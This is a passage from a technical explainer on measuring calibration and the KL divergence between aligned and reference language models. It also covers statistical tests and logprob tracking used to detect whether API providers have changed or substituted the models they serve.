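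Other tests found different errors. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated for choices, slightly too low for single yes-or-no questions, and too high when it judged separately whether each of 28 emotions applied to a text. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) explains why no training method could prevent such differences. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail, and the model gives the same message the same probability at both. Its probabilities can't match the frequency of spam at each company unless it is told about the difference.

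The wording of the question also affects calibration. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), matching the question to the human labellers' definition of relevance improved an ordinary open-weight model's calibration figure from 0.383 to 0.231 (lower is better). *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that an open-weight model's output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's, so a user who can run such a model may not need a special service.

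Preference labels also need to be consistent. A label that changes when the responses swap places is unreliable even if the probabilities are calibrated on average. Artificial Analysis (2026) asked decision models equivalent questions with the options reordered, the labels swapped or a yes-or-no question negated. Mammoth 27B chose the same answer 99% of the time, partly because it often declined to answer, while Drex Max v1.1 did so 91% of the time and Clef 67%.

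The usual remedy for poor calibration is to fit a correction on examples with human labels. Zhuang and colleagues used Platt scaling, which replaces a probability p with

σ(a × ln[p / (1 − p)] + b)

and chooses a and b to fit the labels. A value of a below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. After fitting on 2,257 passages from one year's test, they applied the correction to a later year's, and Jev's Brier score improved from 0.213 to 0.147. The open 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity reached 0.144. On four collections from other fields, the same correction made Jev's average Brier score slightly worse, at 0.214 compared with 0.197.

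The correction therefore has to come from data like the user's own. It also works on stated confidence or the share of sampled verdicts, once the user moves any exact 0 or 1 slightly inwards to keep the logarithm finite. For preference labels, the most direct check is to collect pairs with labels near 0.7 and see how often people agree. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 pairs.

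## Measuring how far a model's outputs have moved

After aligning a model, a developer usually wants to know how far its responses have moved from the reference model's. A small KL divergence limits how much more common any behaviour can become. If the reference model gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of its responses, a policy within 0.1 nats of it does so in at most about 3.7%, and a policy within 1 nat in at most about 22%. These limits hold because merging outcomes never raises the divergence, as in the proof of the best-of-N bound. Developers also use the divergence to compare alignment methods, since two methods can reach the same reward with very different divergences.

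### Estimating the divergence from logprobs

With logprobs from both models, the user can estimate the KL divergence between them by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratios ln[p(y)/q(y)], where p(y) is the probability of response y under the policy and q(y) is its probability under the other model. The average converges to the true divergence as the sample grows, but individual log-ratios vary widely and can be negative. A small sample can therefore give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

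K3, the never-negative estimate in GRPO's penalty, adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero over the policy's responses, so it doesn't change the long-run average. K2 is half the squared log-ratio. It is biased but close to the true value when the two models are similar.

The table shows all three applied to the router example from the first section. The policy is the optimum at a beta of 1, and the true divergence is 0.30 nats.

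| | Log-ratio | K3 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −0.77 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Response B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Response C | 1.23 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Estimate if the draws are A, B and C | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Estimate if the draws are A, A and B | −0.43 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Long-run average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A single K3 value has a standard deviation of 0.22 here, compared with 0.79 for the log-ratio, so the log-ratio needs about 13 times as many samples for the same precision.

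When the models are far apart, K3 can instead have a higher variance than the average log-ratio. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the average log-ratio gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model assigned a much higher probability, making the ratio q(y)/p(y) enormous.

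Their own estimator reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. It computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position, rather than the log-ratio of the sampled token, and adds up the results. If the policy is the four-word distribution from the first section and the reference is a uniform one, the log-ratio is 0.57 when the sampled word is "all" and −1.14 when it is "that", while the exact divergence is 0.17 whichever word is sampled. The method adds little computing time because both models calculate these distributions anyway, but it needs the full distributions.

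*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) saves memory by computing the exact sum over only the k most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one sampled token outside that list. The estimate is unbiased for any k. But an API's top-20 list may omit tokens that the calculation needs.

### Estimates for reporting and for training

An accurate estimator of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient for training. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often that response occurs, but differentiating an estimate from samples captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the gradient of the plain log-ratio then averages zero, so a penalty built this way adds noise without limiting the divergence. K2 gives the correct gradient, even though its estimate of the divergence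 is biased.

Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), which has a different optimum. In the router example with a beta of 1, the policy would end with probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 for A, B and C, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. It compared subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, with differentiating it in the loss, as GRPO does.

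| Estimate | Position | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The configuration with the correct gradient also produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. Zhang and Ba reached a different conclusion for long reasoning traces. They found that putting the penalty in the reward, which penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, did not help when traces were long and rewards reliable. They instead put a corrected token-by-token penalty in the loss, which helped raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. However, they also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy, so the penalty may account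 for only part of the gain.

The exact per-position sum is the best way to report a divergence when full logits are available. Otherwise, the average log-ratio is safer than K3 unless the models are known to be close. For training, including the log-ratio in the reward is a sound default.

### The limit on text alone

All these estimators need both models' probabilities for the same response, and counting how often a response appears in the samples can't provide them for long text. Comparing the two sets of samples directly doesn't help much either, because two sets of 1,000 long responses will probably have no response in common, whether the models are identical or completely different.

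Suppose a user knows every probability under the policy p but can only sample from the reference model q. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on KL(p‖q), and is correct with high confidence for every pair of distributions, it can almost never report a bound above ln N.

The proof uses a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every response at least 1/N of its probability under p, so its divergence from p is at most ln N. If a user draws N samples from the mixture, the probability that they all come from q is about 0.37 for large N. The user then can't distinguish them from samples drawn directly from q. A method that never overstates the mixture's divergence must therefore report at most ln N for these samples, and so for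 samples from q as well.

For 1,000 samples, ln N is 6.9 nats, and a method with 99% confidence will report more than this at most 4% of the time, even if the true divergence is 500 nats. Guaranteeing a divergence of 20 nats would take at least 485 million responses, or about $19 million at the output price used in earlier sections. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for a user who has only samples from both distributions, as with two text-only APIs.

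A safety argument usually needs an upper limit on the divergence, and text is even less useful for establishing one. Suppose an aligned model behaves exactly like its reference, except that one response in 10,000 is text the reference can never produce under top-p sampling. The divergence is infinite, but there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 samples will include no such response.

The theorem covers methods that assume nothing about the distributions, so a user who knows how the policy was built can do better. Best-of-N has a bound that depends only on N and requires no estimate. For soft best-of-N, Phan and colleagues add a lower estimate to the upper one described earlier. For each response the method returns, the user calculates the chance that it would be selected from fresh pools of candidates. This calculation uses only rewards, and it gives the ratio of the response's probability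 under soft best-of-N to its probability under the base model.

Giving up the guarantee of a bound can also make estimates more accurate. McAllester and Stratos fitted probability models to samples and subtracted one estimated entropy from another, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. In a synthetic test with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, while the methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. However, the fitted models had exactly or nearly the right form for the data, which can't be assumed for language.

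### Testing whether two sets of responses differ

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the more modest question of whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. Its test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity between two responses from the first model, plus the same average for the second, minus twice the average similarity between a response from one model and a response from the other.

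In the router example, with a similarity of 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, two responses from the reference model match with probability 0.46, two from the policy match with probability 0.34, and one from each match with probability 0.31. The discrepancy is about 0.17. For long responses, the test counts the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the user shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

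The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five open-weight models with a median probability of 77%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about 10 responses to each. It could also detect fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of code when the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit.

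Other researchers got weaker results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually at about the false-alarm rate. It also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model running on different serving software. A positive result therefore shows that the output has changed, but new serving software or a new watermark could cause that without any change to the weights.

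A negative result proves even less. Suppose one model answers a pair of questions with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while another answers "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" the other half. Both models produce "yes" half the time at each position, so the discrepancy is zero, even though they never give the same pair of answers and their KL divergence is infinite.

The discrepancy is still useful for comparing distances. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But there is no general way to convert the discrepancy to nats, and it only loosely tracks quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between pairs of endpoints.

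### Embeddings, task scores and behaviour rates

The same test can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent each response's meaning. This works well for detecting changes in topic or tone, but it can easily miss a change from "take one tablet" to "take four tablets", because the two sentences may have nearly the same embedding.

Task scores measure only what the user cares about. A model can keep the same accuracy while failing on different questions, or become ruder without its score dropping.

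One advantage of behaviour rates over the other two measures is that they give a lower limit on the divergence in nats. In the factory-reset example from the section on advisers, the share of answers recommending a reset rose from 1% to 50%, so the full divergence between the two sets of answers must be at least 1.61 nats. It may be higher, since other behaviours may have changed too. The user also has to allow for sampling error in both rates.

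### Scoring text with another model

If the reference model has open weights, the user can run it to find q(y), the probability it gives to each of the API model's responses y. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of −ln q(y) over these responses, minus the API model's entropy. The entropy is the average of −ln p(y), where p(y) is the API model's own probability for the response. The user can estimate the first term, but the entropy is missing because the API returns only text.

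An upper limit on the divergence requires a lower limit on the API model's entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that any such lower limit is small if it assumes nothing about the distribution and uses only how often responses repeat. With 1,000 samples, it will rarely exceed about 17.5 nats. Suppose the API model's entropy is 394 nats and its long responses have an average logprob of −400 under the reference model. The true divergence is 6 nats, but the user could guarantee only that it is below about 382.

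Substituting a surrogate model's probabilities for the missing ones gives an estimate of the divergence, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate. If the surrogate's logprobs are too low by 0.05 nats per token, the error over 500 tokens is 25 nats, several times the divergence in this example.

Surrogate scoring works better as a test of whether a provider is serving the open-weight model it advertises. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that draws one response from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks whether the API's response ranks among them as another draw from the same model would. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual responses whose surprisal under the advertised model is too high. If the expected surprisal is 30 nats, with a standard deviation of 5, a response with a surprisal of 48 nats is 3.6 standard deviations above the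 mean. That exceeds a cut-off of 3, so the response counts as atypical.

Honest providers also change the output through temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts. To account for this, the method first fits one temperature to the whole batch. It then compares the number of atypical responses with the number the model produces under a range of legitimate settings. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 responses, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. Adapted versions of the rank-based test and the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin never reached that detection rate once their thresholds allowed for the same legitimate settings.

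Passing this audit doesn't prove that the provider is honest. In one of the 16 settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model family, and the method never detected it at a 10% share, even with 400 requests. The audit also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT-6.

### Logprob tracking and its cost

Logprobs make detecting a change far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the user sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The user repeats this several times and averages each token's logprob to reduce the noise from rounding and batching. The user then compares the averages with earlier ones, using a shuffling test like the one above to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

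The paper tested this on 290 variants of five open-weight models, made by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The table compares logprob tracking with the text-based test and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Annual costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response per prompt every hour.

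| Method | AUC | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Text-based test | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, while the text-based test did so only when about half the weights were removed. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change.

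These results measure how well a method detects a change but give little information about the size of the change. A single step of fine-tuning can be detected even when the model's answers stay practically the same. The test also uses only the first token after one meaningless prompt, so it can't show whether the change affects medical advice or only punctuation. A detected change is a reason to rerun more expensive tests, such as scoring the model's answers to the prompts that matter to the user.

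### Cheaper tests that need only text

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), closes much of the gap by looking for prompts at which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, a small change in either token's logit then greatly changes how often each token appears. Suppose an update raises one of the two logits by 0.03. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.7%, which would take about 40,000 requests to detect clearly. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 95%, which a handful of requests is enough to detect.

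The user finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. The method detected changes about as well as logprob-based methods did, and it cost one thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. If that saving applied to the $146 in the table, a year of hourly checks would cost about $5.

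The method needs a low temperature, which the leading commercial models of late 2026 mostly don't allow. Hidden reasoning also interferes, because the first visible token comes after a long random trace. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead uses biases in models' one-token answers, such as the numbers they pick most often when asked for a random one. The frequencies of these answers can help identify a model's family or check whether an endpoint serves the advertised model, but they are no better than the other tests at showing how far a model's longer responses have moved.
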